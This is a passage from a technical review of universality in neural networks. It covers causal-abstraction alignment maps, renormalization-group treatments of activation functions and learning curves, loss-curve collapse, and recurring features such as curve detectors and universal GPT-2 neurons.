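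Both networks have $n$ neurons, and no neuron in one has the same activations as a neuron in the other. However, $\max(0,c-x)$ equals $\max(0,x-c)-x+c$, so a linear map plus a constant turns the first network's activations into the second's. One could reasonably say that the two networks have the same features in different coordinates.

That is harder to maintain for a deep network. Let $T(x)=2\max(0,x)-4\max(0,x-\tfrac12)$, which rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1. Let $T_k$ be the result of applying $T$ $k$ times, which is a row of $2^{k-1}$ such teeth. Dmitry Yarotsky built deep networks from the identity

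$$x^2=x-\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\frac{T_k(x)}{4^k}.$$

Stopping after ten terms gives a function that is linear on each of 1,024 equal intervals. Between 0 and 1, the one-layer network computes exactly this function with 1,024 neurons, but the deep network needs only ten layers of three neurons. In each layer, two neurons apply $T$ again and one carries the running total. One neuron in the last layer is active on 256 separate intervals, while each neuron in the one-layer network has a single threshold. The one-layer network's 1,024 activations are linearly independent, so no linear map can produce them from the deep network's 30.

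Universal approximation therefore does not support feature universality, even among networks that compute the same function. Supporting it would require a reason why training repeatedly produces similar features. These examples are not evidence against feature universality either, because their weights come from formulas instead of training.

### Matching a network to an algorithm

Flexible functions cause a more direct problem when researchers use them to interpret a network. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) examines this problem in causal abstraction, a method for testing whether a network carries out a proposed algorithm.

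One of their tasks has four inputs. The answer is "yes" if the statements $x_1=x_2$ and $x_3=x_4$ are both true or both false. A natural algorithm computes the two equalities and then compares them. On the input A, A, B, C, the first equality is true and the second is false, so the answer is "no". If we replace the value of the first equality with its value on another input, D, E, F, F, where it is false, both equalities are false and the algorithm's answer changes to "yes". If the network works the same way, some part of its activations holds the value of the first equality, and copying that part from the run on D, E, F, F into the run on A, A, B, C should also change the network's answer to "yes". The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same answer.

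The relevant part may not be a set of neurons. Researchers therefore use an alignment map, an invertible function that turns a layer's activations into new coordinates. They swap some of these coordinates and then apply the inverse map. Most of them use linear maps and train the map to make the swaps succeed, but the definition of causal abstraction does not require linearity. Sutter and colleagues proved that if the map can be any invertible function, every algorithm for a task matches every network that meets five conditions:

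1. One can list the possible inputs in a sequence, as with texts and digital images.
2. Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
3. In every layer, some setting of the activations leads to each possible output.
4. The network is wide and deep enough to give each variable in the algorithm its own coordinate, in the right order, with one to spare in each layer.
5. The network solves the task.

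The second condition almost always holds for transformers with random initial weights, if we ignore rounding. The third can fail if a language model cannot output some of its vocabulary, although Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that this is rare.

The proof constructs the map as another lookup table. The activation patterns that can occur can be listed, so the map can give each one its own value in every coordinate. Any one coordinate then identifies the whole pattern, and therefore the value of every variable the algorithm has computed so far. Swapping coordinates between runs creates combinations that do not otherwise occur. To each of these, the inverse map assigns an unused activation pattern that makes the network give the algorithm's answer. Infinitely many patterns lead to each answer, so there are always enough. The map therefore computes the answer, as an overly powerful encoder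 would for a Turing machine, and the network only converts the assigned pattern into an output.

### Tests with flexible maps

The theorem does not show that training can find such a map, so Sutter and colleagues tested this using invertible neural networks as flexible maps. For the equality task, they trained a three-layer network with 16 neurons per layer to more than 99% accuracy. With flexible maps, the match to the algorithm was nearly perfect in every layer. With linear maps, the match became substantially worse in the third layer, which on its own might have suggested that the earlier layers hold the equalities in a more accessible form. Flexible maps also reached over 80% accuracy on an untrained network with random weights.

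One algorithm, which copies the first input and computes the answer from there in a single step, did not match. Its accuracy stayed near 50% with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the limited capacity of their flexible map, because the activations seem to contain the first input.

They also tested language models on sentences in which, for example, Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone. The correct next word is "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the giver is the person named first or second. The models were from Pythia, a series of open language models, and had between 31 million and 410 million weights. Only those with 160 million and 410 million learned the task. With a flexible map, the algorithm matched untrained models of every size perfectly. It also matched the trained models that had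 failed to learn the task, though less well. The theorem doesn't cover these results because it assumes that the network solves the task.

The 410-million-weight model began to learn the task at about step 3,000 of training. An eight-layer flexible map gave nearly perfect accuracy at every stage, including before training. Linear maps became nearly perfect only once training was complete, and their accuracy roughly followed the model's own performance. The flexible maps did well on new sentences, but their accuracy was low when the sentences contained only names missing from the maps' training data. This suggests that the maps had learned facts about particular names instead of finding a variable the model uses for any name.

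### Restricting the map

The simplest remedy is to allow only linear maps, which cannot in general reproduce the lookup table in the proof. But this works only if the network stores the algorithm's variables linearly. Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that some networks do not, including studies in which language models represent the days of the week on a circle and numbers on a helix. Chris Olah and Adam Jermyn argue that multidimensional features can still count as linear if they behave linearly under addition and scaling.

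A linear map may therefore miss an algorithm that the network uses, while an unrestricted map can match an algorithm that the network does not use. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma. They know of no principled way to decide how much flexibility to allow, and recommend choosing case by case. Even linear maps sometimes gave a higher accuracy than the model achieved on the task itself, so they may have learned part of the task.

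One reply is that the theorem describes an extreme form of overfitting, which a test on new data would expose. Sutter and colleagues largely agree, and suggest that generalisation should be part of the method. In their results, the flexible maps failed on new names but not on new sentences with familiar names, so the new data must differ enough from the old. Untrained networks provide another check, because if an algorithm matches a random network as well as a trained one, the match is not evidence of anything the trained network learned.

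Causal abstraction had already faced a related objection. Aleksandar Makelov and co-authors showed that a swap can change a model's behaviour by activating a parallel pathway instead of controlling the intended feature. Zhengxuan Wu and co-authors replied that such illusions may come from how researchers evaluate the method, and that they depend on the definition of causality. That reply does not resolve the problem with unrestricted maps, because the theorem holds for the standard definition.

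The same difficulty arises when researchers compare two networks. If different inputs always produce different activations in both, some function turns the activations of one exactly into those of the other, because each pattern identifies its input. The existence of such a function is therefore not evidence that the networks share features. Requiring the function to be linear restricts it only if there is enough data. If the two layers being compared each have 1,000 neurons and the comparison uses 1,000 inputs or fewer, a linear map can usually fit the second network's activations exactly, and it could fit random numbers just as well. A good fit on inputs not used to find the map is much stronger evidence. Allowing only rotations makes the test stricter.

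## Universality classes of activation functions in deep networks

Universal approximation holds for almost any activation function $\phi$. The choice matters more in a deep network, because each layer acts on the previous layer's output and small effects accumulate. In *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021), based on research with Boris Hanin, Roberts and Yaida sort activation functions into universality classes by how a signal changes over many layers. They use the term as physicists do, and their calculation is an RG flow in which each step adds a layer.

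### From one layer to the next

In a network with random weights and $n$ neurons in every layer, each neuron receives a total $z=b+w_1a_1+\dots+w_na_n$, where the $a_j$ are the activations of the previous layer. The weights and the bias $b$ have mean 0, with variances $C_W/n$ and $C_b$ respectively. The average of $z^2$ over the neurons of a layer for one input, written $K$, measures the size of the signal.

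Products of different weights average to zero, so $K$ in the next layer is $C_b$ plus $C_W$ times the average squared activation. If the layer is very wide, its totals follow a Gaussian distribution with variance $K$, and the average squared activation depends on nothing else. This gives the recursion

$$K'=C_b+C_W\,g(K),\qquad g(K)=\mathbb E\big[\phi(z)^2\big].$$

ReLU replaces the negative half of the totals with zero and leaves the positive half alone, so $g(K)=K/2$. With $C_b=0$, each layer multiplies $K$ by $C_W/2$. After 50 layers, $K$ shrinks to about 0.5% of its original value if $C_W=1.8$ (a factor of 0.9 per layer) and grows 117-fold if $C_W=2.2$ (a factor of 1.1). $K$ stays constant only at $C_W=2$, which engineers were already using under the name Kaiming initialization.

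The weight variance therefore has the role that temperature has for a magnet, and $C_W=2$ is the critical value. For other activation functions, one looks for a fixed point $K^*$ of the recursion. Each layer multiplies a small deviation from $K^*$ by $C_W\,g'(K^*)$, and Roberts and Yaida require this factor to be 1. They also require

$$C_W\,\mathbb E\big[\phi'(z)^2\big]=1,$$

because this second factor multiplies the squared difference between the totals for two similar inputs of the same size. If it were below 1, a deep network would make the two inputs indistinguishable, and if it were above 1, it would drive them apart. For ReLU, both factors equal $C_W/2$.

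A critical ReLU network still distorts its inputs, though slowly. According to the kernel formula given earlier for wide random networks, the correlation between two perpendicular inputs rises from 0 to 0.32 after one layer, to 0.49, 0.60 and 0.68 after the next three, and to about 0.99 by layer 50. The remaining distance from 1 eventually falls as the inverse square of the depth, far more slowly than exponential decay.

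### Tanh and its class

The function $\tanh z$ begins $z-z^3/3$, so its square begins $z^2-\tfrac23z^4$. For a Gaussian total, the average of $z^4$ is $3K^2$, and therefore $g(K)\approx K-2K^2$ when $K$ is small. The critical values are $C_b=0$ and $C_W=1$. The recursion is then

$$K'\approx K-2K^2,\qquad\text{or}\qquad \frac1{K'}\approx\frac1K+2.$$

Each layer adds about 2 to $1/K$, so at depth $\ell$ the signal size is approximately $1/(2\ell)$, or 0.01 at layer 50. The starting size hardly matters. Two inputs with $K=0.1$ and $K=0.05$ differ by a factor of 2 at first, but by only about 10% after 50 layers.

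For $\sin z$ the same calculation gives $K'\approx K-K^2$ and $K\approx1/\ell$. The power of the depth is the same as for tanh, but the factor in front of it is different, just as two fluids share the exponent $\beta$ but have different amplitudes. Roberts and Yaida show that this holds for smooth functions that are zero at the origin with a nonzero slope there, provided that the first correction to the recursion is negative. The recursion at criticality has the form

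$$K'=K+a_1K^2+a_2K^3+\dots,$$

where the coefficients come from the Taylor series of $\phi$. As $K$ shrinks, the later terms matter less and less, so two functions with the same first few Taylor coefficients become indistinguishable in a deep enough network.

| Class | Activation function | Critical $C_b$ and $C_W$ | Signal size at depth $\ell$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale-invariant | linear | 0 and 1 | constant |
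| Scale-invariant | ReLU | 0 and 2 | constant |
| $K^*=0$ | tanh | 0 and 1 | falls as $1/(2\ell)$ |
| $K^*=0$ | sin | 0 and 1 | falls as $1/\ell$ |
| Half-stable | SWISH | 0.555 and 1.988 | approaches 14.3, but only from below |
| Half-stable | GELU | 0.173 and 1.983 | approaches 3.6, but only from above |
| None | sigmoid, softplus, $z^2$, $z^3$ | none | no critical setting |

The scale-invariant class contains every function made of two straight pieces that meet at the origin. These functions preserve any signal size, so they have a line of fixed points.

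The functions in the last row fail for different reasons. The sigmoid, $1/(1+e^{-z})$, would need a bias variance of $-4$, which is impossible. Subtracting 1/2 turns it into a rescaled tanh and removes the problem. Softplus, $\log(1+e^z)$, is a smooth approximation to ReLU, but no value of $K$ satisfies both conditions. Shifting it to pass through zero does not help, because $a_1$ is then positive and the signal grows. For $\phi(z)=z^2$, the first factor is always 1.5 times the second, so they cannot both be 1.

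SWISH and GELU are also smooth versions of ReLU, but their asymptotic exponents are a poor guide to how real networks behave. Both approach their fixed points as $1/\ell$, but extremely slowly, because the squared deviation from the fixed point has a tiny coefficient in the recursion. From the values that Roberts and Yaida give, a deviation of 1 in $K$ would take about 7,000 layers to halve for GELU and about 350,000 for SWISH. At any practical depth, both behave almost like ReLU. Similarly, a magnet with a slight preference for one axis shows its true class only extremely close to the critical point.

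### How closely the classes match those of physics

All four questions about a claim of universality have answers for these classes. The activation function $\phi$ can vary within a class, while the power with which the signal size changes stays the same. The limit is infinite width followed by large depth. The mechanism is that the finer details of $\phi$ are irrelevant in the technical sense. One can derive all of this from the recursion, without an analogy.

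The exponent changes if $\phi$ is designed so that $a_1=0$. For example, a function whose Taylor series begins $z-z^5/5$ gives $K'\approx K-6K^3$, and the signal falls as $1/\sqrt{12\ell}$. Roberts and Yaida acknowledge in a footnote that they should have required $a_1\neq0$ and defined a family of classes, one for each degree of tuning. Similarly, in period doubling, a hump with a flatter top has a different ratio.

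A second exponent varies within the tanh class without any tuning. The squared difference between two similar inputs of equal size falls as a power of the depth, and the exponent depends on the activation function's Taylor coefficients. It is 1 for every odd function in the class (one for which $\phi(-z)=-\phi(z)$), such as tanh or sin, but 0.8 for a function whose Taylor series begins $z+z^2/2-z^3/3$. Symmetry therefore helps determine the class, as it does for magnets.

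The exponents are also much easier to obtain than those of a real fluid. In an infinitely wide network, $K$ does not fluctuate, and the recursion involves one number at a time. This makes it a mean-field theory, and in physics such theories predicted shared exponents with the wrong values because they ignored fluctuations. Roberts and Yaida therefore calculate what happens at finite width. The variance of the signal size from one random network to another, divided by $K^2$, is approximately

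$$5\,\frac{\ell}{n}\ \text{ for ReLU}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac23\,\frac{\ell}{n}\ \text{ for tanh}.$$

With 1,000 neurons per layer and 50 layers, the typical fluctuation is about 50% of the mean for ReLU and 18% for tanh. The proportionality to $\ell/n$ holds in both classes, with different coefficients. The deviation from the infinite-width theory grows with depth, so it is relevant in the renormalization-group sense, whereas deviations from a Gaussian in sums of random numbers are irrelevant. The theory is useful only when the network is much wider than it is deep.

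Roberts and Yaida checked their formulas numerically but left out the plots because they thought readers could easily repeat the checks. That is reasonable for the recursion itself. But its universality classes describe random networks before training, and the derivation covers plain fully connected layers.

### Avalanches and directed percolation

Others have looked for exponents in the fluctuations themselves. *Universal Scaling Laws of Absorbing Phase Transitions in Artificial Deep Neural Networks* (2023) connected deep networks to the physics of absorbing states, which a system can enter but not leave. The standard model of such systems is directed percolation, in which activity spreads from each site to nearby sites at the next time step and cannot restart once it has died out everywhere. In a deep network, depth takes the place of time. A network without biases has an absorbing state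 if $\phi(0)=0$, because a signal of exactly zero remains zero in every later layer.

Ghavasieh (2025), in *Tuning Universality in Deep Neural Networks*, added the fluctuations of a finite layer to the recursion for $K$. Near zero it becomes

$$K'-K=h+rK-aK^2+\sqrt{2D_1K+2D_2K^2}\;\eta,$$

where $\eta$ is a standard Gaussian random number. The constant $r$ measures the distance from criticality and $h$ comes from the biases and from $\phi(0)$. Both $D_1$ and $D_2$ are proportional to $1/N$ for a layer of $N$ neurons. An avalanche is a run of consecutive layers in which $K$ stays above a threshold. Its duration $D$ is the number of layers, and its size $S$ is the sum of $K$ over them.

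If $D_1=0$ and $h=0$, the noise is proportional to $K$, and at criticality $\log K$ performs an ordinary random walk. The chance that a random walk stays above its starting point for more than $D$ steps falls as $D^{-1/2}$, so the distribution of durations is proportional to $D^{-3/2}$. A walk that lasts $D$ steps typically climbs to about $\sqrt D$, so its size is about $D^{3/2}$ and the distribution of sizes is proportional to $S^{-4/3}$. If the $D_1$ term dominates instead, Ghavasieh predicts distributions proportional to $D^{-2}$ for durations and $S^{-3/2}$ for sizes. These are the exponents for directed percolation without spatial structure, which makes sense when every neuron in a layer connects to every neuron in the next.

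To test this, Ghavasieh constructed one activation function for each class and ran the recursion for 200 million steps with $N=1000$. The exponents agreed with the predictions. The simulation only drew repeated random samples of the totals, without weight matrices, data or training. Stronger evidence comes from an earlier simulation of complete random networks with tanh, which found exponents of 1.53 for durations and 1.33 for sizes. The random-walk theory explains these exponents, which nobody had derived, and gives values of 1.5 and 1.33.

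The evidence for the directed-percolation class is weaker. The constant $D_1$ is nonzero only if $\phi^2$ has a linear term at the origin, and this term is $2\phi(0)\phi'(0)$ for a smooth function. It vanishes for tanh, for sin and for all the other smooth functions that pass through zero. The function constructed for the test has the squared form

$$\phi(x)^2=10^{-20}+10^{-3}x+x^2-\tfrac12x^4.$$

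Taken as a polynomial, this formula for $\phi^2$ is negative for $x$ between about $-0.001$ and 0, so no real-valued $\phi$ can satisfy it there. The simulation can still use the formula because only $\phi^2$ enters the recursion, but the simulation does not show that a network could have such an activation function. The random-walk class therefore has better support as a class of actual networks.

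Even this class exists only if $r$ shrinks faster than $1/N$. Otherwise, the fluctuations disappear along with the noise as the network becomes wider. If one takes the width to infinity first, as in the main calculation of Roberts and Yaida, there are no avalanches.

### Fixed points in function space

An untrained network also defines a probability distribution over functions, because its random weights determine which function it computes. *Criticality in Neural Network Function Space through Wilsonian Fixed Points* (Howard, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) proposes treating the Gaussian process obtained at infinite width as a fixed point, and the corrections at finite width as perturbations that may be relevant or irrelevant. Architectures would belong to the same universality class if they approached the same fixed point and had the same relevant perturbations.

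Howard and colleagues call this framework "purely conceptual". The equation they use for the flow of a coupling $g$ is

$$\frac{dg}{d\ell}=yg-ag^2,$$

which has fixed points at $g=0$ and $g=y/a$. They present it as a schematic example and do not derive $y$ or $a$ for any architecture. Their calculations concern random ReLU networks. With one hidden layer, the error in the kernel falls as $N^{-1/2}$ and the excess kurtosis of the output as $1/N$, both of which already follow from the central limit theorem. For deep networks, they calculate how the correlation between two inputs changes from layer to layer, and arrive at the same critical weight variance of 2 as Roberts and Yaida.

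The RG step is still undefined. Howard and colleagues list several candidates, including averaging over layers or over groups of functions, but leave the choice open. The classification depends on this choice. Finite-width corrections shrink as a network becomes wider and grow as it becomes deeper, so whether they are relevant depends on which change counts as a step. "Universality class" remains a proposal here until someone chooses a step and calculates exponents from it.

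### An RG for learning curves

Training introduces another kind of regularity. A network's error often falls as a power of the number of examples, the number of weights or the amount of computation, a relation called a scaling law. Huang and Deng (2026) write in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* that this regularity invites comparison with universality, but that its mechanism is still under investigation.

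Peraza Coppola, Helias and Ringel (2025), in *Renormalization group for deep neural networks*, developed an RG for the relation between error and the number of examples $P$. They begin with an infinitely wide network trained by gradient descent with added noise. Its kernel determines a list of basic patterns, the kernel's eigenfunctions, and any function the network can learn is a combination of them. Suppose that the target contains pattern $k$ with strength $y_k$. On average, the trained network reproduces it with strength

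$$\frac{\lambda_k}{\lambda_k+\kappa/P}\,y_k,$$

where $\lambda_k$ is the eigenvalue of the pattern and $\kappa$ the level of noise. The network learns patterns whose eigenvalue is much larger than $\kappa/P$ and misses those whose eigenvalue is much smaller.

In many real datasets the eigenvalues approximately follow a power law, $\lambda_k\propto k^{-1-\alpha}$. The boundary between learned and unlearned patterns then lies near

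$$k_P=\left(\frac P\kappa\right)^{1/(1+\alpha)}.$$

For $\alpha=1$, quadrupling the number of examples doubles the number of patterns learned. If the target has $y_k^2\propto k^{-2}$, the patterns beyond $k_P$ contribute a total squared error of about $1/k_P$, so the error falls as $P^{-1/2}$.

The RG step removes the patterns with the largest $k$, which are the hardest to learn, and rescales $k$ to restore the list's original length. Peraza Coppola and colleagues add a weak interaction between patterns, such as one from finite width or a different measure of error. They derive which perturbations grow under the step and which shrink. With enough data, the learning curve approaches that of the Gaussian process, and they calculate the leading correction.

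This is a real RG, with a defined step, a fixed point and relevant and irrelevant perturbations. It has to differ from the usual version in physics because the patterns form a discrete list and the interaction couples all of them, not only neighbouring ones. No single power therefore describes a perturbation's growth at every scale, and Peraza Coppola and colleagues replace this power with what they call a scaling interval. They also note that deep learning has no agreed definition of scale, whereas in a magnet scale is distance.

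This universality is narrower than that of fluids and magnets. Weak nonlinear effects stop mattering when there is enough data, but the exponent still depends on $\alpha$ and on how the target's strengths fall with $k$, which come from the data and the architecture. Two networks trained on different data can therefore follow the same theory with different exponents, unlike samples of xenon and carbon dioxide, whose exponents must match. The derivation also applies only to networks close to the infinite-width limit, with power-law data.

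### The collapse of loss curves

Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*, measured something in trained networks that is closer to the data collapse seen in physics. They trained transformers with about 10 to 80 million weights to predict the next token in images and chess game records, and seven-layer fully connected networks on an artificial task. For each size, they estimated the compute-optimal length of training, the length at which neither a larger model nor a longer run would have made better use of the same computation.

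A loss curve records a network's error during training. Qiu and colleagues subtracted $L_0$, their estimate of the error that no amount of training would remove, from each curve. They then divided the result by its value at the end of the run, and measured time as the fraction $x$ of the run completed. After this rescaling, the curves for networks of all sizes nearly coincided, provided the networks were of the same kind and trained on the same task.

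If the learning rate is constant, the explanation takes a few lines. Suppose the loss after $t$ tokens for a network with $p$ weights is

$$L=L_0+t^{-\mu}+p^{-\nu},$$

with suitable units. Since computation is proportional to $tp$, the best division between time and size satisfies $\mu t^{-\mu}=\nu p^{-\nu}$. At every size, the two terms are then in the same proportion at the end of training. With $r=\nu/\mu$, the rescaled curve is

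$$\frac{r\,x^{-\mu}+1}{r+1},$$

which does not contain $p$. For $r=1$ and $\mu=1/2$, for instance, every network has 1.5 times its final reducible loss when a quarter of the run is complete.

This derivation also predicts that the collapse should fail if the length of training grows with size at any other rate, because $p$ then no longer cancels. For the chess models, Qiu and colleagues estimated that the number of tokens should grow as $p^{1.02}$. When they used $p^{1.2}$ instead, the curves separated, although the final losses became only slightly worse. In the fully connected networks, using one learning rate for all widths also broke the collapse, even among small networks whose final losses were almost identical. The collapse is therefore a sensitive practical test of whether someone has scaled up a network correctly.

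When the learning rate decreases towards zero, the rescaled curves agree more closely than one would expect from the variation between seeds. This is partly because dividing each curve by its final value makes every curve end at 1 and removes random variation that persists through the last part of a run. The rescaling does not guarantee agreement earlier in the run, as the failures show.

"Universal" here means that networks of different sizes share a curve. Each learning-rate schedule has its own curve, and in the derivation the shape also depends on $\mu$ and $\nu$, which can vary with the task. Physicists would call this scaling within one system. To show that helium, xenon and water belong to the same universality class, they had to show that data from all three fall on one curve after adjusting only two constants for each fluid. A comparable result for neural networks would show that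 different architectures and datasets share exponents and a rescaled curve, and would identify a fixed point that explains why.

### Signals, losses and features

None of these quantities identifies what a network has learned to detect. The signal size $K$ is an average over all the neurons in a layer, and rotating their totals does not change it. The calculations of Roberts and Yaida and of Ghavasieh describe untrained networks. A loss curve describes learning, but only with one number for the whole network at each moment. The shallow and deep networks for $x^2$ in the previous section have different features but exactly the same loss on every dataset with inputs between 0 and 1.

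The patterns in the theory of Peraza Coppola and colleagues come closest to features because they are properties of the input that a network learns in a predictable order. But the theory starts from the infinite-width limit, where the kernel fixes these patterns before training begins. Huang and Deng call this a "lazy" regime, in which a network fits its data while its internal features change very little. Feature universality, by contrast, concerns the features that training creates.

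## Features that recur across networks: curve detectors and GPT-2 neurons

Interpretability researchers first studied shared features under the name "convergent learning". In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) asked whether networks that classify photographs equally well also learn the same features. They used the same labelled photographs to train four networks based on AlexNet, an early image classifier. The networks differed only in their random initial weights, and all had accuracies between 58.6% and 58.9%.

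To compare a unit in one network with a unit in another, they calculated the correlation of the two units' activations over many images,

$$r_{ij}=\frac{\mathbb E\big[(a_i-\mu_i)(b_j-\mu_j)\big]}{\sigma_i\sigma_j},$$

where $a_i$ and $b_j$ are the activations, $\mu_i$ and $\mu_j$ their means, and $\sigma_i$ and $\sigma_j$ their standard deviations. The correlation is 1 if the activations rise and fall in exact proportion and 0 if they have no linear relation. For each unit in the first network, Li and colleagues looked for the best match in the same layer of the second.

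| Layer | Units | Share with no match above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | 17% |
| 2 | 256 | 37% |
| 3 | 384 | 63% |
| 4 | 384 | 92% |
| 5 | 256 | 75% |

Some units in the first layer had nearly perfect counterparts, while the worst-matched unit had a correlation of about 0.3 with its closest counterpart. Li and colleagues concluded that networks learn some features reliably and others only sometimes. Mutual information, a different measure of dependence, gave similar results.

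A unit without a counterpart may still respond to something that the other network represents. For example, if one network uses six units to cover the variation among human faces and another uses five, pairing them one to one leaves one unit unmatched. Li and colleagues therefore also predicted each unit from a weighted sum of units in the other network, with a penalty that kept most weights at zero. In the second layer, an average of 2.5 units predicted a unit almost as well as all 256 did. This suggested that small groups of units span the same space in different networks, although the individual units differ. In layers 3 to 5, even sums over all the units predicted poorly, for reasons they did not fully understand, so the evidence for shared groups comes from the first two layers.

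### Curve detectors in four architectures

Olah and colleagues proposed feature universality in 2020 and mentioned "convergent learning" as another name for it. They did not regard correlation as sufficient evidence, because a detector for fur texture and a detector for dogs' bodies could be highly correlated but still differ in important ways. For example, if the dog detector is active on the 100 photographs of dogs in a set of 1,000, and the fur detector is active on those and on 20 photographs of other furry animals, their correlation is 0.90. A picture of a fur coat would distinguish them, since it should activate only the fur detector.

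In *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah (2023) describes a similar problem inside a single network. In the layer just before a dog-head detector forms, the network already has detectors for snouts, fur and eyes. Together these predict a dog's head very accurately, so a classifier trained on the earlier layer's activations will seem to find a dog-head detector that does not exist yet.

Olah and colleagues wanted stronger evidence than correlation. To provide it, researchers would work out what several features detect, then show that the same features form in many models and that the same pattern of weights connects them in each.

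Olah and colleagues had done the first part of this for the curve detectors in InceptionV1. Each of these neurons responds to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels at a particular orientation, and together they cover all orientations. When Olah and colleagues rotated an image that activated one detector, its activation fell and the detector for the next orientation became more active. A curve detector has positive weights from simpler detectors for similar orientations, arranged along the curve, and negative weights from detectors for the opposite orientation. They also set weights by hand to follow this pattern, and the resulting neurons behaved much like the originals. Together, these results are strong evidence about what the neurons do in one network.

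Their evidence that the same features form in other networks was much weaker. They showed curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors in four image classifiers with different architectures: AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50. High-low frequency detectors respond to fine detail on one side and smooth areas on the other, as at the edge of an object in front of a blurred background. They had also seen a couple of low-level features in networks trained on a different collection of photographs. They did not measure how closely the detectors matched or compare the circuits behind them, and they left open whether most features recur in this way. Curves and edges occur in almost every photograph, so their detectors are the most likely to recur. The AlexNet comparison also found better matches in the earliest layers.

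Their general argument started from the first layer. Researchers widely accepted that networks trained on photographs learn Gabor filters there, which detect stripes and edges at particular orientations. Olah and colleagues reasoned that if later layers also have meaningful features, it would not be surprising for those features to recur across networks too. They compared circuits research to cell biology and asked whether it would make sense to study cells in general if every species had different organelles and proteins, or anatomy in general if every species had different organs. If universality held in the strongest sense, researchers could compile a "periodic table of visual features". If it were mostly false, they would have to concentrate on a few important models.

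This argument does not depend on the RG. The comparison with cells even counts against an RG interpretation, because cells in different species share parts as well as large-scale behaviour. Olah did mention the ideal gas law in 2023, but as an example of a large-scale theory with exceptions that a finer theory should predict. He still expected universality to be true "to at least some extent".

### Neurons in five GPT-2 models

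Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, tested universality on a much larger scale. They note that two networks can agree in their outputs, in the algorithm they use, in the information their layers contain, or in what their individual components do. They compared individual neurons across five models with the GPT-2 medium architecture, trained on the same data from different seeds. They assumed that changing the seed is the smallest possible change, so the agreement they found should be a rough upper bound on agreement after larger changes.

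Each model has 98,304 neurons. Gurnee and colleagues ran the models on 100 million tokens of text and correlated every neuron in the first model with every neuron in the other four. But with so many candidates, the best match may be fairly good by chance. They therefore repeated the search after replacing each layer's neurons with random mixtures of them, which approximately rotates the layer's activations. The excess correlation of neuron $i$ is

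$$\varrho_i=\frac14\sum_{m=1}^{4}\left(\max_j r_{ij}^{(m)}-\max_j \bar r_{ij}^{(m)}\right),$$

where $m$ runs over the other four models, $r$ is the correlation with a neuron and $\bar r$ is the correlation with a random mixture. If individual neurons were no more special than random mixtures of them, $\varrho_i$ would be close to zero.

Gurnee and colleagues called a neuron universal if its excess correlation was above 0.5. Only 1,253 neurons, or 1.3%, met this condition. The share was also 1.3% in Pythia-160M, but it was 4.2% in GPT-2 small. The researchers suggest that universal neurons may become rarer in larger models, but size alone cannot explain the figures because Pythia-160M is about as large as GPT-2 small.

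A neuron with a good match in one model usually had a good match in all of them. Among the universal neurons, the best and worst of the four matches differed by about 0.1 on average. Matching neurons also tended to be at similar depths.

Universal neurons are inactive on most tokens and strongly active on a few, as one would expect if each detects one specific thing. To find out what they detect, Gurnee and colleagues wrote several hundred automatic tests, each based on a property that a token either has or lacks, such as containing a digit. The score for a test is

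$$1-\frac{(1-\beta)\,\sigma_0^2+\beta\,\sigma_1^2}{\sigma^2},$$

where $\beta$ is the fraction of tokens with the property, $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the neuron's activation over all tokens, and $\sigma_1^2$ and $\sigma_0^2$ are the variances over tokens with and without the property. A neuron that has one fixed activation on tokens with a digit and another on all other tokens would score 1.

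Most of the neurons that "Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models" classifies belong to a few families. The most common type responds to one word or part of a word. Some of these respond most strongly to a single letter and more weakly to tokens that begin with it, and such neurons exist for 18 of the 26 letters. Other neurons respond to the position in the text or to the previous token, for example when it contains a comma. Still others respond to grammatical properties, such as negation and plurals, or to topics, such as medicine or places in Canada.

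Many universal neurons have near-duplicates in the same model. For example, 105 neurons respond to the token that marks the beginning of a text. The universal neurons therefore outnumber the distinct features they represent.

### What the neurons do

Correlation shows when a neuron is active, but not how it affects the output, so Gurnee and colleagues also examined the neurons' output weights. Some neurons in the later layers raise the probability of a related set of next tokens, such as the years from 1700 to 2050, and others lower it. Neurons that raise probabilities become more common from about the middle of the network, but those that lower them outnumber them at the very end. This pattern was nearly the same for all five seeds, and largely the same in five Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion weights. The pattern concerns the network's overall organisation, so it could hold even if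 no individual neuron had a counterpart in another network.

Gurnee and colleagues tested a few neurons by changing their activations. One neuron in the last layer has large output weights but hardly favours any token over another. The network rescales its final activations to a standard size before it calculates the token probabilities, so a large contribution from this neuron should shrink all the others and make the predictions less certain. To check this, they fixed the neuron's activation at various values and compared the effects with those of 20 random neurons from the last two layers. Higher values spread the probability over more tokens, while the rank of the correct next token changed little. A neuron with nearly opposite output weights had the opposite effect. But in some cases a higher activation made the predictions more certain, so the explanation is probably incomplete.

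Gurnee and colleagues also tested how one neuron affects an attention head, a part of an attention layer that gathers information from other positions. A head is effectively off when it attends only to the first token, which usually contributes very little to the head's output. When they removed the neuron's contribution to the head's input, the head attended less to the first token and its output grew, so the neuron helps to switch the head off.

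These experiments show what particular neurons do in only one of the five GPT-2 medium models. Showing that the best-correlated neurons in the other four do the same would require changing those neurons too. Gurnee and colleagues found a similar pair of opposing neurons in GPT-2 small, which is some evidence that the mechanism for certainty recurs.

### How the threshold moves the result

Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that there is no principled threshold for calling a neuron universal. If two neurons are either on or off, and each is on for 1% of tokens, a correlation of 0.5 means that about half of the tokens that activate one also activate the other, and whether they count as the same feature is a matter of judgement.

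Subtracting a baseline also changes which neurons qualify. Suppose a neuron's best matches have an average correlation of 0.70, and the average for random mixtures is 0.25. The excess is 0.45, below the threshold of 0.5, so the neuron does not count as universal. It would pass the same threshold on raw correlation, the measure that Li and colleagues used. The 8% of AlexNet units with a match in layer 4 and the 1.3% of universal neurons in GPT-2 medium are therefore not comparable. A neuron can also fail because random mixtures of the other network's neurons correlate strongly with it, even though this correlation shows that the other network contains related information.

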